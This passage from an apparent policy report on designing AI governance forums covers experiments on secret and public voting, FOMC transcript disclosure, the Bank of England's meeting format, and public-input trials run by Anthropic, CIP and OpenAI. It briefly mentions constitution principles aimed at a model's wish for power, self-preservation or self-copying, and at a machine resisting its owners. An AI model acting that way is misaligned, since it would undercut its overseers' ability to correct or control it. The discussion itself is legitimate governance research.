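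The trouble came from the strong members, who never lied in the straw poll under secrecy but, when only votes were public, misreported their evidence 19 per cent of the time and withheld it another 5 per cent. A strong member who shares good evidence helps a weak colleague vote correctly, which makes it harder for the observer to tell which of them is strong. In the model, the observer gives a member who votes correctly a 33.5 per cent chance of being strong if everyone shares their evidence, but a 37.7 per cent chance if nobody does. The strong members also lost nothing by lying, because the observers judged each person by their own vote and hardly considered whether the group had decided correctly.

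Private talk helped somewhat. In committees where one strong and one weak member had conflicting evidence and change was right, the error rate was zero under secrecy, 23 per cent when only votes were public and 45 per cent under full publicity. The lies may not have been the only problem. Pairs of weak members with conflicting evidence also blocked a correct change more often when their votes were public (76 per cent, against 54 per cent under secrecy), though that difference falls just short of statistical significance.

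Fehrler and Hughes conclude that theorists should be careful about assuming that people will share all they can when some would gain by sharing less. The best-informed people may be the ones who gain by withholding what they know. An engineer who knows that a safety test misses a certain fault might say nothing in a closed workshop, vote against the test on the record, and look far-sighted when the test fails. Keeping discussion private protects people who fear looking ignorant, but it does not reduce competition for credit.

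One remedy would be to publish only the group's decision, so that members share the credit for it. But a company's representative could then block a rule without outsiders knowing who had blocked it. The experiment could not measure how serious this problem would be, because none of the participants had a stake in which option won.

The Zurich experiment also cannot show whether a committee should hold an exploratory stage at all, because every committee held a straw poll and a chat before voting. Its results compare different records of the same discussion. Goeree and Yariv's study does compare committees that could talk with committees that could not. Fehrler and Hughes describe information sharing in that study's open discussions as perfect, even where members had a clear reason to withhold what they knew. They conclude that open chat makes voting rules matter less but does not remove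 the difference between secrecy and publicity.

### Talk before acting together

Non-binding talk usually helps in coordination experiments, as theory predicts. *Does pre-play social interaction improve negotiation outcomes?* (Brañas-Garza, Cabrales and colleagues, 2020) cites three studies, published between 1992 and 2001, in which such talk raised the players' total gains. *Communicating Frames in Negotiations* (McGinn and Nöth, 2012) reviews a wider set of studies and describes an experiment by Jordi Brandts and David Cooper that measured the effect of letting people reply.

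Brandts and Cooper put one supervisor in charge of four employees in a "weak-link" game, in which the lowest effort by any employee limits what the whole group produces. When the supervisor could only offer financial incentives, the incentives lost the firm money. Effort was three times as high when the supervisor could also send messages, and five times as high when the employees could reply. The messages that worked best asked for high effort, explained how everyone would benefit and praised the pay, whatever it was. Talk had its full effect within five rounds. Shared reporting of AI incidents has a somewhat similar structure, since one company that withholds its failures leaves a gap in everyone's data.

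Talk also helps in social dilemmas such as the prisoner's dilemma, where the basic models predict it won't. David Sally's meta-analysis of experiments from 1958 to 1992 found that people cooperated 40 per cent more when they had talked first. They promised to act unselfishly, relied on each other's promises and mostly kept them. This counts against the assumption that people lie whenever it benefits them.

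McGinn and Nöth also cite experiments in which free discussion reduced cooperation, so results vary a good deal around the average. Keeping a promise in a laboratory usually means giving up a few dollars, while an AI company that delays a model as promised may lose its lead in the market.

### Talk before bargaining

In the double auction that Valley and colleagues studied, a buyer and a seller each privately know what an item is worth to them. They submit offers at the same time and trade only if the buyer's offer is at least as high as the seller's. The buyer has reason to bid below the item's value to them, and the seller to ask above it, so they sometimes miss a trade that would benefit both. For example, if both values can be anywhere from 0 to 100 and the price is halfway between the two offers, then in the best equilibrium without talk, a seller who values the item at 40 asks for about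 52 and a buyer who values it at 60 bids about 48. They don't trade, although trading would have gained them a combined 20.

Pairs who talked first avoided many of these failures. They agreed on a single price that reflected both their valuations, and both then offered it, although no rule required them to.

Robert Forsythe, John Kennan and Barry Sopher found a less encouraging result in a 1991 study of strikes, which used bargaining games where only one side had private information. According to Brañas-Garza and colleagues, communication did not make the outcomes more efficient. These participants talked during the bargaining rather than before it, but the two games also differ in who knew what, so comparing them cannot show whether talk works only as a separate stage.

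Brañas-Garza and colleagues tested the effect of a separate conversation stage before negotiation. They recruited business students in Dijon for a wine tasting followed or preceded by games, and analysed the results for 536 of them. One group went straight to the games. The others first spent 30 minutes together in small groups, in one of five conditions: conversation alone, or conversation while tasting water, wine, water with snacks, or wine with snacks. All the students later negotiated a job contract in pairs, one as the employer and the other as a recruitment agent. Some pairs had five issues to settle, such as salary, signing bonus and number of trips, and others had two. Each student knew how many points a given term was worth to them but not to the other side, so pairs could gain by finding out where their priorities differed.

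Every pair reached an agreement, and none of the five social conditions produced better agreements than no contact. When there were only two issues, students who had only chatted beforehand scored about six points (roughly a tenth) lower than those who had not met. The social half-hour also did not increase trust, which Brañas-Garza and colleagues measured by how much money participants were willing to send one another in the hope of a return.

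In *Around a table*, a 2019 summary of the work, Brañas, Cabrales and colleagues call the benefit "a rather precisely estimated zero". That is too confident for the harder negotiation, where conversation alone raised scores by an estimated 4.7 points, with a standard error of 3.8. The true effect could plausibly be anything from a loss of 3 points to a gain of 12, on scores that averaged more than 80. The experiment is good evidence that half an hour of pleasant conversation doesn't greatly improve the results of a negotiation, but it doesn't exclude a moderate benefit.

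A more purposeful conversation had better results in experiments on teams. Swaab, Lount and colleagues (2021), in *Setting the stage for negotiations*, asked opposing teams to discuss goals that both wanted but neither could reach alone. *Negotiating With a Team?*, INSEAD Knowledge's summary of the research for practitioners, describes one study in which 284 MBA students negotiated the sale of a television show. Some teams first spent five minutes discussing shared goals, while the rest began negotiating immediately. The teams that had discussed goals achieved joint gains 9 per cent higher, worth about $391,000 per group in the fictional deal.

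In a second study, 582 MBA students negotiated over a film. Discussing shared goals helped only if each team had already prepared its own goals, and only if the two teams held the discussion together rather than separately. In a final study by Swaab and colleagues, discussing shared goals again led to more collaborative bargaining than small talk did. It worked best when the teams talked about treating each other fairly and dividing the gains fairly.

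The idea that a shared goal can calm rival teams is much older. Stern, Sternthal and Craig, in *Strategies for Managing Interorganizational Conflict*, had three-person groups of business students play a manufacturer and a wholesaler negotiating the price and quantity of surgical instruments. The experimenters deliberately provoked conflict, then found that giving the groups a common goal or exchanging members between them made the students' ratings less hostile. But these ratings measured only how the students felt, and in Dijon a friendlier mood did not lead to better contracts.

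### Why the bargaining results differ

Part of the explanation is that the comparison groups had different opportunities to talk. In the double auction, pairs without communication could only submit a number. In Dijon, students who skipped the social half-hour could still exchange information during 15 minutes of spoken bargaining. Valley and colleagues therefore tested the effect of being able to talk at all, while Brañas-Garza and colleagues tested the effect of adding an earlier conversation to a spoken negotiation. Governments and companies negotiating over AI can nearly always talk during the negotiation, so the Dijon experiment is closer to the choice they face.

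Swaab and colleagues also added a conversation to a negotiation that already allowed talk, but they found a gain. Their teams discussed the matter they were about to negotiate. The students in Dijon could not have used the earlier half-hour to look for trade-offs, because they received their roles and private point tables only when the negotiation began. They also negotiated as individuals. Teams tend to trust each other less than individuals do, according to INSEAD Knowledge, so a good conversation has more distrust to reduce. Delegations from rival AI companies, or from the United States and China, would probably be more like the teams.

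McGinn and Nöth offer another reason: people learn from early talk what kind of encounter they are in. McGinn, Nöth and Katherine Milkman tested this with three people dividing money. Before bargaining, each had to send the others messages from a fixed menu of remarks that were mostly about either fairness or competition. Groups with the fairness menu divided the money more equally. When participants saw a menu but did not have to send anything, the two menus made no difference. In records of an earlier experiment on company takeovers, the same researchers found that competitive messages made the final deal less likely to include all three parties, and that the opening exchanges alone predicted whether the parties would split the gains equally.

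A forum's opening session may therefore do lasting harm as well as good. If delegates to a meeting on AI begin by discussing who is ahead and who could more easily walk out, their later negotiation may be harder than if they had not talked beforehand. Organisers who want the benefit that Swaab and colleagues found would give each side time to prepare and then ask both sides what they need from each other. Few negotiators do this by habit. When Swaab and colleagues asked professionals taking an MBA how they usually opened a negotiation between teams, 44 per cent mentioned small talk and only 4 per cent mentioned shared goals.

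### What students and small stakes cannot show

The participants in Zurich earned about 57 Swiss francs each, or roughly $60, for two hours, and those in Dijon about €25. Brañas-Garza and colleagues argue that business students are suitable subjects because most of them will become managers or entrepreneurs and negotiate for a living. That fairly answers the complaint that students are unlike negotiators, but the stakes were still small. A weak member in Zurich who admitted to changing their mind lost perhaps a franc or two, whereas a safety researcher who publicly reverses a position may lose a promotion. The pressure to stick to a recorded view could therefore be much stronger outside the laboratory.

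Real experts also care about the outcome, a motive that the experiment deliberately kept weak. Fehrler and Hughes paid observers very little for correct group decisions, so that members would not try to get the answer right out of kindness to them. Someone who believes that a model could help terrorists build a weapon may not care how changing their mind looks. The experiment shows that concern for reputation can distort a discussion, but not how often it outweighs concern for the outcome.

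The students learned the colour of the jar as soon as they had voted. With AI, it may take years to find out whether a safety threshold was set at the right level, and if the rule prevents an accident, nobody may ever know. Observers would then have little to judge experts by except their confidence and consistency, which might make experts even less willing to change their minds in public.

Nobody in these experiments had to think of a new option. The committees chose between two jars, and the negotiators chose terms from a printed list, so the experiments did not test Fisher and Ury's argument for a separate brainstorming stage. They offer evidence on candor but almost none on capture, because no sponsor chose the question or the participants. In every study, the people who talked also made the decision, so the results cannot show whether a ministry or a company would act on conclusions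 reached in someone else's forum.

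## Field evidence on private and recorded deliberation

Members of the Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC), which sets US interest rates, risk their professional standing when they change their minds, whereas the students in Zurich risked a few francs. In 1993 most members were surprised to learn that a written record of their past discussions existed and that the public would probably read it. The pressure for disclosure came from Congress rather than from concern about how the committee debated, so researchers can compare how the same people talked before and after 1993.

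### How the transcripts came out

The Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC) has 19 members: seven governors and the presidents of the 12 regional Reserve Banks. All of them join the discussion, but only 12 vote at a time. From the 1970s, staff taped the meetings to help them write the minutes, and members believed the tapes were then wiped. Staff did record over the tapes, but they first typed up a nearly verbatim text and kept a copy. Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2017), in *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC*, recount how this emerged in October 1993, when Representative Henry B. Gonzalez was pressing the Federal Reserve to be more open. Most members found out on a conference call on 15 October. The Fed soon agreed to publish the old transcripts with a five-year lag, and members could reasonably expect the same for future ones.

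Alan Greenspan, the committee's chairman, had argued against any such release. Two days before the call, Greenspan (1993) told Congress that publishing tapes or transcripts would make the meetings "nearly unproductive", and that delaying publication would only reduce the problem. In another statement to Congress that year, which Hansen and colleagues quote, he worried about making public members' "half-thought-through, but nonetheless potentially valuable, notions".

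The public could already see how each member voted and read minutes that summarised the arguments without saying who made them. The change therefore resembled a move from public votes with private talk to full publicity, two of the conditions Fehrler and Hughes compared in the laboratory, except that the record was released after a five-year delay. Financial markets can learn little about future policy from transcripts that old, so any effect on members should come mainly from concern for their reputations.

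### Measuring a change in conversation

Hansen and colleagues compared the four years before the change with the four years after it, using the 19 members serving when it happened. They analyzed two parts of each meeting separately. In the first, members reported on the economy after weeks of gathering information. In the second, Greenspan proposed a policy and the others responded.

Some of their measures were counts of words, statements, questions and numbers. They identified what members talked about with a topic model, a statistical method for finding groups of words that tend to occur together. The model produced 40 topics, including inflation, trade and commodity prices, and estimated how much of each member's speech went to each. They then selected the topics that best predicted disagreement with Greenspan, using 1,205 positions that the economist Ellen Meade had classified by reading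 the transcripts.

A before-and-after comparison can mislead because the economy changed during these years. The Fed also began to edit the transcripts lightly after 1993, which may have removed short interjections. Hansen and colleagues therefore also compared newer members with more experienced ones. Outsiders know less about a newcomer's ability, so a newcomer has more to gain from impressing them and more to lose from looking foolish. Lawrence Roos, a former president of the St Louis Reserve Bank, remarked that "a young, career-oriented President who's got a family to feed" tends to oppose the governors more gently. If concern for reputation matters, newer members should change more than experienced ones, whereas a recession should affect everyone's conversation.

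The table's last two columns show how much more a member changed than a colleague with 20 more years at the Fed, as a percentage of the committee's average before the change.

| Measure | All members, economy discussion | All members, policy discussion | Extra change for newer members, economy | Extra change for newer members, policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words | +10% (weak evidence) | +30% | No clear difference | No clear difference |
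| Statements | No clear change | −16% | No clear difference | −34% |
| Questions | No clear change | −29% | No clear difference | −52% |
| Numbers cited | +53% | +45% | +48% | +78% |

In the policy discussion, members spoke less often but for longer and asked fewer questions, as people do when they read out prepared remarks. Newer members withdrew from the exchange most. They kept to a narrower set of topics and became slightly less likely than experienced colleagues to use language that signals dissent.

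The evidence that newcomers stopped disagreeing is much weaker than the evidence that they stopped joining in. The estimated difference in dissent is small (3.5 per cent) and loses statistical significance when the model uses 70 topics instead of 40. When Hansen and colleagues directly classified who had voiced dissent, they found no significant difference between newer and experienced members.

### Better prepared, or just more careful?

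Newer members cited more figures in the economy discussion and, relative to their experienced colleagues, raised a wider range of topics than before. Hansen and colleagues interpret this as a sign that newer members were preparing more. Economists call it the discipline effect when people work harder because others can judge their work.

A check by Hansen and colleagues weakens the evidence from the count of numbers. They repeated the analysis as if the change had happened in October 1990, when nothing relevant had occurred, and again estimated an extra rise of about 48 per cent, although that estimate was too imprecise to rule out zero. The share of time spent on data-related topics is stronger evidence. It rose by 24 per cent more for newer members after the real change but did not rise after the imaginary one.

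Preparation should make a member's remarks more informative, and conformity should make them less so. To weigh the two effects, Hansen and colleagues built an influence score in two steps:

1. They compared the topics that each member raised in the economy discussion with those that every other member raised later, in the policy discussion.
2. They gave a member more credit if the colleagues who took up the same topics were themselves influential, much as a search engine ranks a page higher if important pages link to it.

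Hansen and colleagues also calculated the influence score from one meeting's policy discussion to the next. Newer members gained influence on both versions of the score. Their extra gain in influence over the whole committee was between 1 and 7 per cent, depending on the measure of similarity. Their gain in influence over Greenspan from one meeting to the next was between 2 and 12 per cent. Hansen and colleagues conclude that the benefit from preparation was at least as large as the loss from conformity.

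That conclusion needs some caution, because the score measures whether colleagues later talked about the same subjects, not whether anyone learned something true. Conformity could even raise the between-meeting version of the score. If the committee's concerns carry over from one meeting to the next, a newcomer who sticks to everybody else's topics at one meeting will seem to have anticipated the discussion at the next. This objection is weaker within a single meeting, because newer members' topics in the economy discussion had become less like their colleagues'. Hansen and colleagues say their result doesn't show that US monetary policy improved.

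### Who stopped dissenting

Meade and Stasavage (2008), in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, had studied the same event earlier and found that members voiced less dissent from the chair's proposal after they knew about the transcripts. Swank, Swank and Visser (2006) report the raw counts in *Transparency and Pre-meetings*. Voting members voiced disagreement 48 times out of 325 in 1989–1992 and 27 times out of 320 in 1994–1997. Dissenting votes fell from 35 to 13.

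This is consistent with the finding about preparation, since members can bring better evidence and still keep their objections to themselves. For a forum on AI safety, the objections may matter more than the statistics, because a committee can get test results in writing but may learn that a test is badly designed only if someone is willing to say so in the meeting.

Voiced dissents fell much more steeply among governors, from 17 to 5, than among Reserve Bank presidents, from 31 to 22. The difference lasted. *How Natural Language Processing Will Improve Central Bank Accountability and Policy* (Calomiris and Mamaysky, 2020) cites figures showing that governors cast 204 dissenting votes between 1957 and 1993 but only four in the following 20 years, while presidents cast 72 in that later period.

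Yet when Hansen and colleagues excluded the governors (other than Greenspan) from their analysis, their results became stronger. Both findings can be right, because their method detects only differences between newer and experienced members. If all the governors became quieter regardless of experience, the method would miss it.

### Meetings before the meeting

The governors may have moved their arguments elsewhere. They work in the same buildings in Washington, while the presidents are scattered across the country. Calomiris and Mamaysky argue that governors settle embarrassing disagreements outside the meeting so that the transcript shows harmony.

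Swank and colleagues explain why experts would want to do this. In their model, three experts must choose between two options. An able expert always reads the evidence correctly, a less able one guesses, and nobody, including the experts, knows which experts are able. Outsiders never learn which option was right, so they judge the experts by whether the experts agree with each other. If half of all experts are able, outsiders should put each expert's chance of being able at about 64 per cent when all three agree. When one disagrees with the other two, that expert's chance falls to about 17 per cent, while the others' chances stay at 50 per cent.

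The experts don't want to be the only one to disagree on the record, so they have good reason to meet beforehand and agree on what to say. If everyone can attend the earlier meeting, the real debate moves there and readers learn nothing from the transcript. If only some can attend, they may settle on a position before hearing what the others know. In the model, this usually makes decisions worse than if the formal meeting had stayed private.

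The model doesn't always favour secrecy. If the experts couldn't meet beforehand, a public record would lead to the best decisions. Private committees can also decide badly when a change would be justified only if all three experts' evidence supported it. Outsiders then take any change as a sign that the experts agreed, so experts who care enough about their reputations will sometimes adopt a change on weaker evidence.

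Greenspan had predicted that publication would lead to "one-on-one pre-meeting discussions". Laurence Meyer, a governor from 1996 to 2002, later described a similar practice. At first Greenspan visited each governor privately before the FOMC met. Later he used a board meeting the day before, which the Reserve Bank presidents did not attend. Meyer found the discussion there "a much truer give-and-take" than the prepared statements that followed.

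However, Meyer joined after the change, so his account cannot show that publication caused these conversations, because chairs may always have sounded out their colleagues. Swank and colleagues ruled out one other explanation for the new harmony, that the committee faced easier decisions after 1993. By their count, the committee changed interest rates twice as often in the later period, and most of the changes were increases, which are less popular with politicians.

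### Whether the discussion still matters

Recent work suggests that FOMC members still deliberate in recorded meetings, not only in private. Riboni, Ruge-Murcia and Tran (2025), in *Deliberation and Policy Outcomes*, used the wording of meeting transcripts to estimate each member's policy position and track it through the rounds of a meeting and from one meeting to the next. They found that members learn from one another within a meeting and influence one another across meetings. An emotional tone had little effect on members' positions, but it predicted dissent well.

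Committee members can learn from one another without changing the decision. The University of Texas at Austin's *How the Fed Makes Decisions* (2025) reports that the chair's preferred change in interest rates passes almost one-for-one into the final decision, while other members' preferences have only a weak effect. On such a committee, candid discussion matters mainly if it persuades the chair, perhaps over several meetings. Meyer thought this did happen: "The seeds were sown at one meeting and harvested at the next."

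### The Bank of England's two days

The Bank of England faced the same question in 2014, when it confirmed to Parliament that it taped its rate-setting meetings and deleted the tapes once the minutes were published. The Bank asked Kevin Warsh, a former Fed governor, for advice. Its committee already met over two days. On the first day, members tried out explanations and interrupted each other. On the second, each member explained a policy choice, usually from a prepared script.

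Warsh (2014), in *Transparency and the Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee*, recommended that the Bank publish transcripts of the second day after five to ten years, but neither record nor transcribe the first. Fuller minutes would set out the competing arguments from the first day. The Bank largely agreed and chose a delay of eight years. Hansen and colleagues think it is sensible to treat the two days differently, because a record of the second day can encourage preparation without interrupting a live debate.

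Of the cases here, the Bank's arrangement comes closest to separating exploration from decision. But Warsh relied on interviews, recordings of meetings and existing research, and nobody has shown that the arrangement led to better interest rate decisions. The same members explore on the first day and vote on the second, so the Bank doesn't have to pass ideas from one group to another.

Warsh became chair of the Fed in May 2026. *Warsh's gamble* (Rugaber, 2026) reports that he sharply cut what the Fed tells the public after its meetings. *Silence by Trump's Fed chief risks rattling markets* (Raw Story, 2026) adds that he is reducing how often the committee votes on rates. Researchers will find it harder to learn from these changes than from those of 1993, because the chair chose them himself and made several at once. They will also have to wait at least five years for the first transcripts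 if the current lag remains.

### Constitutions, ministers and lobbyists

Comparisons from outside central banking are less precise. The political theorist Jon Elster compared the convention that wrote the US constitution in Philadelphia in 1787, which met in secret, with the French constituent assembly of 1789–1791, which debated before public galleries. He argued that secrecy let the Americans change their minds and strike bargains, while an audience pushed the French towards grand speeches and fixed positions. But an audience also makes it harder to argue openly from self-interest, so speakers have to find reasons that could appeal to everyone. Elster thought this could do some good even when speakers were insincere, because a speaker who has claimed to serve the public may have to act accordingly. The two assemblies also differed in their politics and the dangers they faced, so the comparison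 cannot isolate the effect of secrecy.

In *Deliberation Behind Closed Doors* (2007), Daniel Naurin tested whether publicity makes business lobbyists argue in a more public-spirited way, and found little sign that it does. Lobbyists who want something from an official already have reason to explain in private how it would benefit others. In public, they must also show their own members that they are fighting for the members' interests.

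Swank and colleagues cite work by David Stasavage on attempts to make the EU's Council of Ministers more open. Ministers tended to present a united front despite their divisions, and used subsidiary committees to keep disagreements from becoming public.

### What carries over to AI forums

The FOMC made binding decisions both before and after 1993, so its members were always responsible for the outcome. Only the record of their discussions changed. The case therefore provides evidence about privacy, but not about whether people think better when their discussion doesn't bind anyone. An AI forum that is both private and non-binding might produce franker discussion than the FOMC did, or less careful discussion because no decision depends on it.

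Delaying the release of transcripts offers less protection than organisers might hope. FOMC members questioned each other less after 1993, even though nobody outside would read their words for five years. An engineer at an AI company might worry more, since an old admission about a faulty safety test could prove expensive in a lawsuit. Publishing the arguments without names, as the Chatham House Rule permits, is closer to the minutes that the Fed issued before 1993.

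Organisers may also be able to get the benefits of preparation without recording the conversation. They could ask each participant to submit signed evidence for publication, then have the group discuss it in private. Participants would have to defend their data in public but could still ask a naive question or abandon a weak argument. The Fed's experience makes this design plausible but doesn't test it.

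Privacy is also riskier when participants work for companies that a rule would affect. Federal conflict-of-interest law covers the Reserve Bank presidents, and the whole committee works towards goals that Congress set. By contrast, an AI standards committee may include employees of rival developers, each of whom would profit from a different rule and could weaken a requirement in private.

Recording the formal session might not solve this. Large developers could agree on a position through a trade association or over dinner, then present it in the recorded meeting as their separate expert opinions. Academics, small firms and civil society groups, like the Reserve Bank presidents, would hear the argument only after others had settled it.

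## Company trials of public input into the rules for AI models

When an AI company asks the public how its models should behave, the public makes suggestions and the company decides, whereas members of the Fed's interest-rate committee vote on the questions they have discussed. Anthropic and OpenAI have both run trials of public input since 2023 and published enough detail to show what became of many of the suggestions.

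### A constitution written by a thousand people

Anthropic trains its Claude models partly with a method it calls Constitutional AI. The method uses a list of principles, most of them instructions such as "Choose the response that is least threatening or aggressive." For each prompt in a large database, a grader model compares two possible answers and picks the one that better fits a principle. Training then makes the new model more likely to give that kind of answer. In 2023 the list had 58 principles, which Anthropic's employees had written themselves, drawing on sources such as the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights.

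That year Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) asked members of the public to write an alternative list. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) reports that they used a survey company to recruit 1,002 US adults who roughly matched the population in age, gender, income and region. They admitted only people who had recently discussed generative AI with friends or family and read news about it, because participants in unfiltered pilots had submitted confused or irrelevant statements. Huang and colleagues assumed that the filter would not skew the sample much, since 58 per cent of Americans had by then heard of ChatGPT or used it. But having heard of ChatGPT is a much weaker requirement than having talked about AI in the past month.

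The participants used Polis, an open-source website where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and add their own. Each had to cast at least 30 votes before adding a statement. Together they proposed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

Polis sorts people into opinion groups by how they vote, and in this trial it found two. Huang and colleagues scored each statement by estimating the share of each group that agreed with it and multiplying the two shares. A statement scores 0.81 if 90 per cent of both groups support it, but only 0.60 if everybody in the first group and 60 per cent of the second do. This stops a large group from outvoting a small one that strongly objects. The lowest score among the statements included in the constitution was 0.723, which corresponds to about 85 per cent agreement in both groups.

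A threshold that high also excludes views that most participants held. The news outlet Democracy Technologies reports that 56 per cent of participants agreed that the AI should prioritise the needs of marginalised communities, with 25 per cent against. It also reports that 58 per cent agreed that the AI should actively correct historical injustices, with 27 per cent against. Neither statement entered the constitution.

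Staff then merged overlapping statements and reworded them as instructions, which left 75 principles. Participants took part in only two of the eight steps in the process.

| Step | What participants did | What staff decided |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the public | Nothing | US adults who already followed generative AI |
| Opening the process | Nothing | The question, and 21 opening statements, seven of them based on Anthropic's constitution |
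| Proposing and voting | Wrote 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes | The minimum of 30 votes |
| Moderating | Nothing | Which statements to remove or reword, leaving 275 |
| Selecting | Supplied the votes behind each score | The formula, and a limit of 95 distinct ideas |
| Merging and rewording | Nothing | The final text |
| Training and testing | Nothing | The prompts, the size of the model and the tests |
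| Releasing | Nothing | To keep the model as an experiment |

The limit of 95 ideas came from Anthropic's constitution, which contained 95. Huang and colleagues worried that training might fail on a text of a very different length, so the length of the company's document determined how much the public could say. The opening statements probably mattered less, because only the first few voters were likely to see them.

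CIP alone moderated the statements, using criteria it had agreed with Anthropic. It removed, for example, a statement that the AI should report illegal activity, on the grounds that no change to a constitution could give the model that ability. Anthropic lists these judgement calls in its post about the trial, *Collective Constitutional AI*, and concedes that reasonable people could disagree with them. Several people merged statements independently and settled their differences by consensus, which limits the influence of any one person's taste but not of views the whole team shared.

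### How the public's text differed

Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* prints the public's constitution together with the company's. About half of the concepts in the two overlapped. The public put more weight on balanced and objective answers and on accessibility. Its principle about being "adaptable, accessible, and flexible to people with disabilities" had no counterpart in the company's list. The public's principles also tended to describe good behaviour, while the company's described behaviour to avoid.

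The texts also differ in a way that matters more for safety. The last 15 of Anthropic's 58 principles deal with threats to humanity and with the model's own goals, such as any wish for power, self-preservation or copying itself. Only a few of the public's 75 principles cover this ground, including one for choosing the response "least likely to control, rule, or lead humans" and another against threats to eradicate humanity. Participants may have been concerned about these risks but not thought to raise them, because the invitation read "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!", which was unlikely to make them think of a machine that might resist its owners.

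Some of the public's principles are also too vague to settle anything. Principle 4 favours the response with "the most good qualities", and principle 74 the one that is "most acceptable". Filtering for near-universal agreement tends to let such statements through. Participants also had no chance to say which principle should take priority when two conflict, as honesty "without filter" might with discouraging unlawful acts, and Huang and colleagues left those trade-offs to the model.

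### Two models, one difference

Anthropic trained two small models, one on each constitution, using the same data and settings. They performed almost identically on ability tests. On a broad test of knowledge and language, the model trained on the public's constitution answered 72.3 per cent of questions correctly, and the model trained on the company's answered 72.4 per cent. On school mathematics, they scored 85.6 and 85.2 per cent respectively.

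The clearest difference was in social bias. Anthropic asked the models questions about situations without giving them enough information to answer, then checked whether they relied on stereotypes. The public's model showed less bias on all nine dimensions tested, with the largest reductions for disability and physical appearance. Anthropic described the difference as "clear but small". The public's text also added something new about disability, so it is plausible that this contributed to the reduction there.

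Human raters also chatted with two models at once and chose the answers they preferred, making 500 comparisons for each pair of models. The comparisons showed no significant difference in helpfulness. The result for harmlessness, the measure closest to safety, is the least clear. Huang and colleagues report a gap of 22 points in favour of the company's model on the Elo scale, which comes from chess ratings. This means raters would prefer the company's model about 53 per cent of the time, and the paper describes the gap as only just statistically significant. But the paper's table labels the same score "harmfulness", which would reverse its meaning, and Anthropic's post reports no significant difference.

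The public's emphasis on objectivity seemed to show in its model's answers. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public's model explained at length why scientists consider it real, while the company's model declined to answer. The public's model declined to answer political opinion questions more often than the company's model did.

The trial may understate the effect a public constitution can have. Anthropic trained both models on the same set of prompts and later called this "likely a mistake", because some of the public's principles were barely relevant to any of the prompts. It also had no direct way to measure how closely either model followed its constitution.

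The trial also compared only two constitutions, so it does not show whether the public process itself reduced bias. Anthropic's staff might have reduced bias just as much by revising their own list and adding a line about disability. To tell whether the public process made the difference, researchers would need to train and test models in the same way on several constitutions from the public and several from staff or outside experts.

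### OpenAI's assembly on risks

CIP ran its alignment assembly with OpenAI over two weeks in June 2023. OpenAI acted as a "committed audience", which meant it would attend a discussion with participants, consider the results and respond to them, but it did not promise to adopt anything. According to Democracy Technologies, CIP took no money from OpenAI or Anthropic and kept editorial control of both processes.

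The Collective Intelligence Project's *Participatory AI Risk Prioritization* (2023) describes a survey in which a representative sample of 1,000 Americans considered possible endings to a sentence about what they wanted to ensure to make AI safe for the public. On a website called AllOurIdeas, participants saw two endings at a time and chose the more important one. They could also add their own. The organization's staff wrote 92 of the 136 statements in the final pool, but participants wrote all five of the highest-ranked ones.

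The top-ranked statement was that people should fully understand AI systems and not rely too much on something they don't understand. The second was for sufficient regulation, and the lowest-ranked was for scrapping regulations and letting the technology "run wild". As a group, statements about oversight, public understanding and governance ranked above every specific risk, including misuse.

The organisers built the exercise around evaluations, the tests that developers run on models, because a company could act on a list of risks to test for. The participants, though, cared more about who supervises the companies. OpenAI could write its own test for overreliance, but it could not provide the outside regulation that participants wanted.

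During moderation, CIP also removed statements that it considered impossible to act on, giving the example "We(humankind) should not be dabbling in AI AT ALL." A company could act on that, at least in part, by not building a system. Few people may have held this view, but removing it meant that nobody would find out how many did. An organiser looking for practical results had reason enough to remove such statements without any company interfering.

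Six participants later discussed the results with OpenAI, and there was some sign of candor. One woman who used ChatGPT every day worried about a new kind of dependency and said, "I see myself falling into that same trap." Unlike her, OpenAI's staff had an employer to protect and more to lose from frankness, and the company's written response was much more guarded. The company agreed that overreliance needed more thorough evaluation, listed work already under way and expressed support for research in line with the recommendations.

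Like CIP's roadmap, an article on OpenAI's own forum had promised more. In *Shaping artificial intelligence through collective intelligence*, Andresen (2023) wrote that the list of risks would "inform model evaluations and release criteria". In its response to the report, OpenAI named no evaluation or release rule that it had changed or would change. OpenAI did what it had agreed to do as a committed audience, and the participants had no further claim on it.

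### Ten grants and a moving target

In 2023 OpenAI also paid outside teams to design and test new methods of public input. OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024) describes ten teams, which each received $100,000. A committee of OpenAI employees and outside experts chose them from nearly 1,000 applicants. Their methods included video discussions, public audits of models, and voting with tokens to show strength of feeling.

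Many of the teams found that opinions changed often, "even day-to-day". OpenAI concluded that a process should be thorough enough to reach deeper values that change slowly, and sensitive or frequent enough to detect changes in opinion. Any constitution based on a single round of voting might therefore have been different if the vote had been held a month later. People may change their minds after learning something, they may answer almost at random when they have no settled view, or different people may take part on different days. Only the first explanation would be a reason to keep updating a model's rules.

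In one team's sessions, an average of 85 per cent of participants supported a clause saying that the policy they chose should be expanded and updated as new issues arose and AI improved. The same team found that every guideline it produced with US participants, even on vaccine information, had more than 72 per cent support among Democrats, Republicans and independents alike. That fits the high agreement in Anthropic's trial and suggests that partisan division is not the main obstacle to public rule-writing, at least when organisers look for statements that both sides can accept.

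Recruitment was a bigger problem. Some teams found that people recruited online were more optimistic about AI than others, and that optimists were more likely to approve of how models behaved. A company that recruits online may therefore overestimate how much the wider public approves of its models' behavior. Most teams also struggled to reach people with poor internet access.

OpenAI said it would form a "Collective Alignment" team to build a system for collecting public input and encoding it into its models.

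### The public and the Model Spec

OpenAI's equivalent of a constitution is the Model Spec, a public document that sets out how its models should behave. *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (February 2025) attributes some changes in the document to pilot studies with about 1,000 people. OpenAI published a larger account in *Collective alignment* (August 2025).

For that exercise OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries, around a third of them in the United States. All could read English. Each person reviewed five to 20 prompts that OpenAI had chosen because people might reasonably disagree about the best answer. They ranked four possible answers to each prompt and explained their choices. They did not comment on the Model Spec itself, which is long.

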